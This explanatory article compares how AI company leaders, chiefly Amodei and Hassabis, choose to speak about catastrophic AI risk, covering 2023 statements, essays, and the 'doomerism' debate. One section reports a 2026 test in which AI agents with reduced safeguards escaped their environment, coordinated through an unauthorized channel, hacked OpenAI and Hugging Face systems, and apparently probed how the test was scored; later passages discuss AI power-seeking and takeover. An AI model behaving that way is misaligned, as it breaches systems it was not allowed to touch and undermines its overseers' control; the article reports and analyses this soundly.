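# How AI executives explain their own choices about speaking on catastrophic risk

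## Who is speaking, and what they choose when they speak about catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or future. If someone used an AI model to help design a pathogen and the resulting pandemic killed one person in ten, that would be a catastrophe, though probably not an existential one. Reasons to dismiss the risk of extinction therefore don't necessarily apply to other catastrophic risks.

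The leaders of the largest AI companies differ in how often, how plainly and in how much detail they talk about catastrophic risks. Several have explained why they speak up or hold back, and their explanations do not agree.

In September 2026, The New Indian Express divided the scenarios they have in mind into two broad groups. Either an AI that can improve itself ends up controlling people, or a rogue state or other malicious people use AI to cause harm. Experts have imagined routes such as a lethal pathogen, governments manipulated into conflict, and the disruption of food, energy and communications networks. Fears about loss of control usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. They also involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones.

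Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, described the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous". It found early signs of some relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable such a loss. Some individuals do offer estimates, known in the field as p(doom), for "probability of doom". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%. In ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Carnegie Mellon professor Sauvik Das said existential risk received media hype out of proportion to its likelihood. Without an agreed figure, executives have to decide for themselves how to handle a risk they cannot measure, and they have much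 more room to choose their words.

### The seven speakers

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies are pursuing stock market listings that could value them at trillions of dollars, according to NDTV. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own AI models. The roles of the other four have all changed since late 2025, so readers of an older quotation need to know which job the speaker held at the time.

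Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and ran it until August 2026. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery business. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over the laboratory, including development of the Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu still headed it when Business Standard published *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* at the end of November 2026. Hassabis therefore no longer manages the models whose risks he discusses.

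Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left after 12 years over disagreements with Zuckerberg about the future of AI. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs in Paris, where Alex LeBrun is chief executive, as Observer's *Yann LeCun's Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) reported. AMI builds "world models", systems that learn to predict how physical environments behave. LeCun considers large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, a dead end on the way to real intelligence. He held this scientific view while at Meta, and it is now also the premise of his company.

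Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, is chief executive of Microsoft AI. In March 2026 Microsoft narrowed his job to superintelligence and frontier models, meaning models that are among the most generally capable of their time. The change, described in GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure, elevating former Snap exec*, removed the consumer Copilot products from his responsibilities.

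Elon Musk is chief executive of both SpaceX and Tesla. His AI company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, merged with SpaceX early in 2026 and became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, he agreed on X to rename it SpaceXSI after President Trump changed the executive branch's term from "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence". He gave no date for the renaming, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk backs SpaceXSI rebrand as Trump pushes 'SI' over 'AI'* (2026). Many news reports still call the company xAI.

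### Two public texts from 2023

Two short documents from spring 2023 serve as a baseline because they show what most of these people were willing to sign before the later arguments began.

In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological threats to humanity, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. According to the press release carried by AAP (2023), developers should use the six months to work out protocols that would make powerful systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Musk.

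Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| What the signatories asked for | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium as the fallback | That reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
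| Signers among the seven | Musk | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman (then head of Inflection AI) |
| Absent from the prominent names | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, LeCun, Suleyman, Zuckerberg | LeCun, Musk, Zuckerberg |

None of the seven signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. This does not show who was more concerned, because the two texts differed greatly in what they committed signers to do. The pause letter contained a deadline and a technical threshold, so a laboratory head who signed it would have been promising to stop his own work. The extinction statement committed signers to no specific measure, so an executive could sign it and start a larger training run the same day without contradicting himself.

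An executive's missing signature is also weaker evidence of their views than it seems. Three DeepMind researchers signed the pause letter, The Decoder reported, although Hassabis was not among the prominent signers. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page lists two co-founders of xAI, but Musk is not among its leading names. Colleagues can evidently differ over whether to sign, and a person can warn about a danger for years and still not sign a particular statement.

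### The test incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 a security test at OpenAI went wrong, and much of what executives have said since refers to it. The company was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal and take actions on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. An unreleased OpenAI model was the main driver. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with Redwood Research, another independent research organization. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Sky News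 Arabia's summary of METR's findings (2026). The investigators thought the agents' main aim was probably to understand how the test was scored. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Days after OpenAI's first disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had hacked into three outside organizations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. The Anthropic and Meta models had less to escape from, because they already had internet access, either by design or by accident. ABC News noted that in all of the incidents the testers had deliberately removed safeguards to find the models' limits.

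### Four choices

An executive who speaks about such events, or about the larger dangers they may point to, makes at least four decisions: how often to raise the subject, how to frame it, how much detail to give, and whom to address. These are largely independent.

How often leaders speak about catastrophic risk is the easiest choice to count and the hardest to interpret. A leader who rarely mentions catastrophe may think it improbable, or may think it probable but believe that public warnings do harm. Frequent talk doesn't necessarily show concern either, since LeCun returns to the subject to deny the danger. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

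Framing affects how listeners interpret an event. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, Hassabis called the summer's hacking incidents "early warning shots" (The News International, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026). He said that today's systems are not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could follow within a year or two if security did not catch up. This framing reassures listeners about the present and alarms them about the near future, though a speaker could have used the same facts to do only one of these. A speaker can also use a conditional warning to propose a drastic response without asking anyone to act now. Suleyman wrote in November that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call on everyone to stop AI development until they could design it out. *'Stop AI development if….': Microsoft AI chief warns against machines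 gaining consciousness* (Business Today, 2026) also quoted him as saying that he has seen no evidence of conscious AI.

The extinction statement is brief and names no mechanism. The Center for AI Safety said that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might open up the discussion. The brevity also makes the statement vague, a fault that some of the analysts who spoke to ABC News found in warnings of catastrophe in general. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, led to a 37-page technical report from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis from METR and Redwood. But OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Because OpenAI chose those dates, and the missed warning signs went back weeks before the breach,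 the length of the reports is a poor measure of the company's candour.

The choice of audience can change a message more than any of the other choices. Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that the top laboratories should coordinate on safety, which would mean telling third parties how capable their models are. This would make the laboratories more open to outside parties, but not necessarily to the public. In September, Musk pointed back to his 2014 comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. In October, while discussing a possible merger of SpaceX and Tesla on a call with financial analysts, he said there was "a lot to be gained from cooperating on developing superintelligence software" (Los Angeles Times, *Behind Elon Musk's plans for a mega-merger of SpaceX and Tesla*, 2026). Someone who heard only the first remark would get a different idea of what Musk thinks superintelligence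 is from someone who heard only the second, though the two do not contradict each other.

Some messages reach both employees and the public. Hassabis addressed his August note to Google DeepMind's staff, and Google published it. He wrote that AGI felt close and that it was critical to get the next steps right for humanity. A few paragraphs later he wrote that the business was in "an incredibly strong position".

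### Stated reasons and motives

A stated reason is the explanation a speaker gives for speaking or holding back. A motive is what actually moves the speaker, and outsiders can only infer it. The two can coexist, so finding a convenient motive does not refute the stated reason, though people often assume it does.

Hassabis, for example, explained that he was handing over daily operations to gain "the time and space to focus on the big picture" and to influence what is to come. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described a laboratory in the middle of a restructuring after model delays and a series of prominent departures. His explanation may well be true, because Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing such a role, and Hassabis was already spending much of his time on engagement outside the company. It was also convenient, because it let both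 men announce the change without dwelling on the delays. Public information doesn't show how much each consideration mattered.

Outsiders can check the reason an executive gives. Each reason rests on a premise about the world, for instance that warnings frighten people into passivity or that the public learns best by using a product, and that premise can be right or wrong regardless of who holds it. The reason also implies a way of speaking, which outsiders can compare with how the executive actually speaks. If Hassabis gave up running a laboratory in order to shape the arrival of AGI, he should be spending his time on that. His appearance in Dublin two months later fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with Google having wanted a new manager for Gemini.

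## Amodei: talk mainly about risks, and avoid sounding like propaganda or prophecy

Dario Amodei has twice explained in writing how he thinks people should talk about the future of AI. The first time was in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about the good that AI could do. Before describing the benefits, he gave four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about them and would probably keep talking a lot about risks.

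| Reason | Premise | Way of speaking it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Market forces will deliver many benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change the risks | Spend most of the words on risks |
| Propaganda | Listeners distrust a company that praises its own technology, and too much self-promotion is bad for the person doing it | Ration the talk about benefits |
| Grandiosity | It is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world alone, or to see technical goals in religious terms | Describe practical goals, and don't pose as a saviour |
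| Science fiction | A futuristic tone makes claims seem unreal and brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable | Use sober terms and avoid the imagery of a subculture |

Only the leverage argument is a reason to talk about risks. The worries about propaganda, grandiosity and science fiction are reasons to be careful when talking about benefits, and an executive who had only those worries could address them by saying nothing.

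### The leverage argument

Amodei makes the leverage argument briefly in words, but it is easier to test in symbols. Suppose a year of public talk about benefits raises the chance of getting them by *b*, and a year of talk about risks lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *r*. If the benefits are worth *B* and a catastrophe would do *C* in harm, then talking about risks does more good whenever *r* × *C* is greater than *b* × *B*. Amodei thinks *b* is small, because companies will develop and sell useful AI whatever anyone says about it, but he doesn't think *r* is small.

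The argument doesn't require a catastrophe to be likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *B* and *C* are equal, and that talk could cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4% but could raise the chance of the benefits only from 90% to 90.1%. Talking about risks would then do ten times as much good as talking about benefits, even though the benefits were 18 times as likely. An optimist can therefore accept the argument, and Amodei considers himself an optimist. In July 2025 he told the Big Technology Podcast that he felt obliged to warn about the risks because the world could be so good if everything went right, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025).

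Amodei claims that "our actions can greatly change" how likely the risks are, but a company can do safety research or delay a model without giving a single interview. His advice about public speech also assumes that legislators, competitors or voters will act differently because they heard about the risks from him. The record he described fifteen months later in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) is mixed. Anthropic had supported transparency laws for AI developers in California and New York, and both passed. It had also pushed hard for controls on chip exports and for "judicious regulation", which US policymakers had largely rejected. He did not say how much Anthropic's public statements contributed to either result. If warnings change very little, then *r* is close to zero as well, and executives should probably spend the time on something other than talking, rather than talk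 about benefits instead.

The premise about benefits is also weaker than it looks. Amodei limits it to "many (not all)" of them, and the rest of his 2024 essay shows why that qualification matters. In two of the five areas he covers, biology and neuroscience, he expects powerful AI to speed up discovery enormously, and companies have obvious reasons to pursue the cures. In the other three, he repeatedly stresses effort and choice. He says very fast growth in poor countries is a "dream scenario" that won't happen by default. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and he thinks the triumph of liberal democracy is perhaps not even likely. On work and income, he expects people will have to fight for a good outcome.

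The leverage argument therefore implies that he should talk about spreading the benefits almost as readily as about preventing a catastrophe. Counting a failure to share the cures as another risk would rescue the argument, but "risk" would then mean anything that depends on people's choices. It may be better anyway to talk about whatever people can still change, good or bad.

Warnings can also reduce benefits. Amodei lists nuclear power among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back, and he observes that when a technology really is held back, the cause tends to be a collective political decision. Public warnings from the heads of AI companies could contribute to such a decision about AI. The calculation above treats talk about risks as having no effect on the benefits. A fuller version would subtract whatever benefits the warnings delay, and the result would depend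 on how accurate the warnings were and how people responded.

### Propaganda, grandiosity and science fiction

Amodei worries about propaganda for two reasons. Listeners may suspect that a company praising AI is trying to distract them from AI's downsides. He also thinks it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time talking your book, a financial expression for promoting what you own. Both reasons apply only to people with something to sell. A university biologist who expected AI to eliminate most cancer could say so every day without raising either concern, but the leverage argument, if it is right, applies to the biologist too.

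Amodei's role at Anthropic makes his rule hard to follow. When the host of the July 2025 interview asked why he expected powerful AI so soon, he pointed partly to Anthropic's revenue, which had grown from $100 million to $1 billion during 2024 and had passed $4 billion by the middle of 2025. He said two more years of such growth would take it into the hundreds of billions, though he was not predicting this. He offered the figures as evidence that AI was advancing exponentially, which is also why he considers the dangers urgent, but they would have worked equally well in a pitch to investors. He cited Anthropic's commercial success again in January 2026, when he wrote that people had advised him to stop opposing government policy in public, and that the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold during the year it had publicly opposed such policy. He meant to show that companies can speak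 up without hurting their business, but if speaking up did Anthropic so little harm, it is weak evidence of sacrifice.

Amodei objects to grandiosity partly as a matter of taste, since he finds it off-putting when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also objects to the idea that a company should shape the world on its own. He has been more consistent about the second objection than the first. Near the end of the 2024 essay, he predicts that many people will be "literally moved to tears" by what AI makes possible, and he calls the prospect a thing of "transcendent beauty". But he claims only a small role in bringing it about and says everyone will have to contribute.

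Amodei says his objection to science fiction is its tone, and that the technologies themselves may well be possible. He considers mind uploading, or running a human mind as software, almost certainly possible in principle, but leaves it out of his forecasts because he thinks practical obstacles probably put it beyond the five to ten years he is discussing. He also prefers "powerful AI" to "AGI", because he thinks the older term has gathered too much hype. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. By July 2025 he was calling "AGI" and "superintelligence" meaningless and comparing them to marketing terms.

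He has found this rule difficult as well. In a footnote he admits to breaking it by drawing on a novel by Iain M. Banks at the end of the 2024 essay. In 2026 he opened with a scene from the film *Contact* and headed his section on loss of control with "I'm sorry, Dave", a line spoken by the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His footnote fairly points out that there are few sources of ambitious thought experiments about the future besides science fiction. This suggests that the subject alone can make a person sound like science fiction.

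### Why he wrote about the benefits anyway

Amodei wanted to correct people who took him for a pessimist or a "doomer". His larger reason was that he thought fear alone does not motivate people enough. He argued that they also need something to fight for, an outcome good enough for everyone that they will put their quarrels aside. He later wrote that he found it odd that both accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, and AI safety advocates had failed to provide this. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he says that while writing he kept thinking how beautiful the future would be "if we can just get the landmines out of the way".

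He then predicted that powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Cancer deaths and new cases might fall by 95% or more, and the human lifespan might double to about 150 years. These predictions, coming from the chief executive of an AI company, are the sort of talk he had said could come across as propaganda.

Amodei's rule was to talk mainly about risks, and one long essay about benefits does not break it. He says at the start that he is describing what happens if everything goes right, and that he could easily be wrong. He also discusses at length what would slow progress, such as the speed at which cells grow, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, and laws and institutions. In the Fridman interview he rejected the idea that AI would invent every possible technology within days of surpassing people, and said that those who believe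 it neglect the laws of physics. He also rejected the view that the great changes will take 50 or 100 years. Readers can dispute any of these estimates, but they are not prophecy, because he says what would make them wrong.

The essay is harder to reconcile with the leverage argument. If talking about benefits changes very little, a long essay about them is mostly wasted effort. Amodei's answer has to be that hope gives people a reason to deal with the risks, so describing the benefits indirectly lowers the chance of catastrophe. This is consistent, but it gives up the assumption that only talk about risks has much leverage. The right mix of hope and fear then depends on how audiences respond to each, and Amodei stated his view on this with conviction but gave no evidence for it.

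### The rules of January 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers, asked for the same restraint, and gave three rules. He explained in a footnote that prophecies of doom are unhelpful for basically the same reasons as prophecies of salvation.

Amodei says discussions of AI risk should avoid "doomerism," a word he uses in two senses. The narrow sense is the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considers false and self-fulfilling. The wider sense is thinking and talking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Much of the later argument arose because he used one word for both.

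**Acknowledge uncertainty.** Amodei says that AI may advance much more slowly than he expects, and that some of the dangers may never appear. In July 2025 he put the chance that models would stop improving within the next two years at 20% or 25%. If that happened, he said, his warnings would look silly and everyone would make fun of him, which he was willing to accept. His phrasing is not always so cautious. In the 2026 essay he writes that if the exponential trend continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. The only uncertainty he expresses there is whether the trend will continue, and listeners easily forget that condition, as Amodei knows. He told Fridman that people would clip his estimate of 2026 or 2027 and cut out the caveats, but he gave it anyway.

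**Intervene as surgically as possible.** This policy rule also affects speech, because it limits what a speaker may ask for. Amodei argues that laws burden people who doubt the risks and who may be right, and that clumsy laws often backfire. He recommends starting with transparency requirements for the largest developers and adding stronger rules if stronger evidence appears. In his view, saying that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake "simply leads to backlash".

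He supports these rules with recent history. He writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts. They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash was then inevitable, he says, and the subject became polarized. By 2025 and 2026, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions instead of its risks.

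If this account is right, it qualifies the leverage argument in an important way. A badly worded warning would have a negative *r*, because it would make catastrophe more likely by discrediting the people trying to prevent it. But Amodei presents the account as his impression, names none of the sensational voices, and cites no evidence that they caused the change.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, explained the backlash differently in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He attributed it mainly to a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. He also thought that people had grown complacent because the predicted disaster had not yet happened. He conceded that worried people had made mistakes, including the 2023 pause letter and some proposed laws that would have applied to models trained with too little computing power to justify regulation.

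Both explanations may be partly true, but some of Amodei's own remarks favour Mowshowitz. In another footnote he says that the public, unlike policymakers, seems very concerned about AI risks. If sensational language had put people off the subject, the public would probably have lost interest too. Near the end of the essay, he attributes the failure of even simple safety measures to the money at stake, which could be trillions of dollars a year. That would explain the policymakers' behaviour even if social media had played no part.

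### The argument over "doomerism"

Amodei had objected to being called a "doomer," but in 2026 he applied the word "doomerism" to others. Mowshowitz called this a slur, or at least an ad hominem attack. He thought the essay was good in many ways and consistent with what Amodei had said before. But he took its central message to be that AI might kill everyone, and that nobody should say so too plainly or propose anything too costly. He also endorsed a longer critique by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who objected to the labels and thought Amodei had played down the stakes and had not engaged with the actual arguments for very high risk. Part of their complaint is that a high estimate of the risk is not sensational just because some of the people who hold it are.

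Critics who say Amodei penalizes plain speech point largely to his vocabulary. He calls the danger of AI acting against humanity "autonomy risks", a phrase that Mowshowitz thought sounded far too civilized for a scenario in which AI takes over or everyone dies. The mild phrase makes the danger easy to ignore for anyone who would rather not listen. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, had a related complaint. In Shapira's *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Stewart and the host discuss their overall reaction under the title "The Missing Mood", meaning the absence of the feeling that a belief ought to produce.

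Amodei's text answers some of this well. The label is mild, but he writes repeatedly about AI exterminating humanity, and he imagines a security official calling powerful AI perhaps the most serious national security threat ever. Anyone who reads the section will know what he fears. But many people will only see a summary, and summaries tend to keep the way he positions himself. Mowshowitz pointed to one with three million views that cast Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* likewise described him as presenting himself as "the adult in the room".

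The charge of caricature concerns the argument that an AI trained to pursue many different goals may learn to seek power in general, because power is useful for almost any goal, and may eventually take it from people. Amodei replies that supporters of this argument mistake a vague theory for proof. He also says it assumes an AI that obsessively pursues a single narrow goal, when real models have turned out to be psychologically far more complicated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called this second objection a misunderstanding in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. He said writers describe an AI that wants only paperclips because the example is easy to follow, and that an AI that wanted a hundred different things would find power just as useful. Yudkowsky is right about what the argument assumes, but it is still an open question whether current training methods will produce an AI that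 seeks power for this reason, and Amodei's experience with real models counts for more on that question.

Amodei writes that many people have been thinking about AI risks "in an analytic and sober way" for many years. This sentence is the best defence of him, and Mowshowitz left it out when he quoted the passage. Amodei is criticising the voices that became prominent, not everyone who is more worried than he is. He also accepts much of what worried people say. He thinks an AI could become destructive because of science fiction in its training data, strange moral conclusions or an unstable personality, and that this possibility is enough to create an existential danger. He denies only that this outcome is inevitable, or that anyone can show from first principles that it is probable.

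Amodei weakens this defence a few pages later, when he contrasts the view that AI could never turn on people unprompted with the view that it inevitably will. In a footnote he names LeCun as someone who, as he understands it, holds the first view. He names nobody who holds the second, but attributes it to many who adopt "the doomerism I described above". The label therefore once again covers sober researchers who find the power-seeking argument convincing. The contrast also leaves out people who think an AI takeover is more likely than not but still avoidable. Amodei calls the danger a real risk with a "measurable probability", but he gives no number, so readers can't tell how far his view is from theirs.

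Stewart also accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic's position was that it should act as if the pessimistic scenarios might be true until it had enough evidence that they were not. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone yet had. The two statements are easier to reconcile than Stewart suggests, because the first concerns Anthropic's own conduct and the second concerns laws that bind others. Amodei explains that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs itself, but a law forces those costs on others. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence before coercing people than before restraining oneself. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic has applied the standard fairly, since it used similar arguments against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he considered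 remarkably well targeted.

Amodei is least cautious when he discusses slowing down AI. He calls the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, yet he describes stopping or even substantially slowing AI as "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could enforce an agreement. That claim can also be self-fulfilling, since governments have less reason to attempt an agreement if the people who run AI companies say none is possible. He does allow for a slight slowdown, in which export controls on chips hold back autocracies and democracies use the extra time to build AI more carefully.

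Mowshowitz noticed that Amodei does not mention preparing the means to slow down in case they are needed. He suspected that Amodei felt he couldn't be seen discussing it, so he did not treat the omission as much evidence of Amodei's real view. This is a guess about motive, but Amodei's rules give grounds for it. When a speaker says that he limits his demands partly to avoid a backlash, listeners can't tell whether he left a measure out because he thinks it is wrong or because it would sound extreme. Amodei closes by urging those closest to the technology to "simply tell the truth" about humanity's situation. The January essay gives only one set of recommendations, and he could have made his own view clearer by separating what he thinks governments ought to do about the danger from what he thinks they would accept.

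## Hassabis and Google DeepMind: speak about risk as scientists do

Like Amodei, Demis Hassabis prefers sober language, but his reason has less to do with how audiences react. He thinks nobody yet knows how large the risk from AI is, and that an honest speaker has to admit it. He told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that he identifies as "a scientist first and foremost". In a published conversation with Manyika, he called the scientific method arguably humanity's most important idea for making progress.

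Hassabis's argument, pieced together from several interviews, is roughly that very capable researchers disagree about whether people will be able to control advanced AI, so the evidence must be too thin to settle the question. He considers the stakes enormous, because AI might cure most diseases or destroy civilization. In his view, a responsible speaker therefore admits the uncertainty, calls for research to reduce it, and does not promise salvation or doom. He calls this attitude "cautious optimism".

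### From Facebook's motto to climate science

"I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," Hassabis told Perrigo in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. He was rejecting an old Facebook motto that, according to TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream*, had encouraged engineers to release their technologies first. He compared some people in his field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". By the time the interview came out in January 2023, ChatGPT was famous, so readers could easily take his remarks as a comment on OpenAI.

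By October 2023 Hassabis was calling for new institutions as well as better industry practices. At a Toronto event co-hosted by the Public Policy Forum (2023), he said the industry should use "the scientific method" instead of breaking things and fixing them afterwards. The same week, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit, he said the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. DailyAI's *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) quotes his argument that governments had taken too long to coordinate on the climate and "we can't afford the same delay with AI". He told Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, that oversight could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments. Suleyman and the former Google executive Eric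 Schmidt had recently proposed a similar body, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023) reported that Hassabis conceded no existing model of regulation was "directly applicable" to AI. The climate comparison works best on coordination, because greenhouse gases and AI models both cross borders, and in both cases everyone may gain from restraint while each country or company gains from carrying on. It works less well on the science, because much of the IPCC's authority comes from agreement among climate researchers, and an equivalent body for AI would have to spend much of its time reporting disagreement.

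Climate change is also an awkward precedent for someone who recommends speaking as scientists do. Climate scientists spoke carefully for decades and stated their uncertainties, and by Hassabis's account the world still responded too late. In April 2025 he told Perrigo that he didn't expect collective action on the climate to come quickly enough to make a meaningful difference, and that he was counting on new technology instead, including AI. The cost of giving up fossil fuels may explain more of the delay than the way scientists talked, but there is a lot of money in AI too, so careful speech may work no better there.

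His other favourite comparison is with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many countries fund together. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he hoped that the world's best minds would come together in something like a CERN project to "carefully complete the final steps" before anyone deployed AGI. Google would then have to share the last and perhaps most valuable stage of the work. He admitted that the geopolitical climate made cooperation difficult, and Axios (2025) had reported a few months earlier that he had no specific recipe for achieving it.

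Hassabis's most detailed proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, is modeled on financial regulation instead. It asks the United States to set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded organization that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Companies would keep building AGI separately, and the body would test their models before release. Hassabis hoped this would lead to international standards, but the proposal is much less ambitious than a CERN for AGI.

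### Why he gives no p(doom)

When Fridman asked for his p(doom), Hassabis said he didn't have one, because a number "would imply a level of precision that is not there". He said only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he found sobering enough. He had been blunter in an early 2024 interview. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he pointed out that LeCun disagreed with his Turing Award co-winner Geoffrey Hinton, who is far more worried about AI, and concluded that it was "nonsense to put a probability on it".

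He has a good point about the question. Fridman described p(doom) as the probability that human civilization destroys itself, which would include a nuclear war that had nothing to do with AI. Other people use the term for extinction, or for any very bad outcome, over a decade or over a century. Amodei also dislikes the term, but in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) put that precise figure in its headline, although nobody had defined the event it referred to.

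The argument about precision is weaker, because a probability can express ignorance as well as knowledge. Suppose someone thinks two camps of experts are equally likely to be right, and one camp puts the risk at 20% while the other puts it at practically zero. That person's own estimate should be about 10%, which already accounts for the disagreement. If a single figure looks too exact, a speaker can give a range. "Between 1% and 30%" expresses a lot of uncertainty but is much more informative than "non-zero", which also describes the chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth next year.

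The IPCC itself defines its terms for likelihood numerically. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. But the IPCC has temperature records and physical models to work from, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI escaping human control. A probability range based on guesswork could look more scientific than it is, which is a fair reason to refuse to give one.

Disagreement among experts doesn't show that the risk is moderate, either, because one of the extremes could be right. Hassabis told Perrigo that the right answer was "somewhere in the middle". He went on to say that nobody knows enough to quantify the risk, so he may have meant only that it is sensible to be agnostic.

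How much the missing number matters depends on what a speaker wants done. If a safety measure removes a share *s* of the risk and costs *k* times as much as the catastrophe would, it is worth having when the probability of catastrophe is greater than *k*/*s*. To use invented figures, a testing programme that removes a tenth of the risk, at a thousandth of the cost of a catastrophe, is worth having if the risk is above 1%. A long halt that removes half the risk, at a twentieth of that cost, is worth having only if the risk is above 10%. Knowing that the risk is "non-negligible" may be enough to justify the tests, but it isn't enough to decide whether to support the halt.

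This has become a practical problem for Hassabis. The standards body he proposed could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary", and in September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, The Indian Express reported. Whoever decides that a slowdown is necessary will need some idea of how large the danger is, even if they don't put a percentage on it.

Hassabis is much more willing to put numbers on other uncertain things. In his July essay, he suggested that AI's impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times as fast. He also estimates when AGI will arrive. In April 2025 he told Perrigo it was perhaps five to ten years away, and Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reports that he repeated that estimate in December. After he changed jobs in August 2026, he said two to three years in Mint's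 *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

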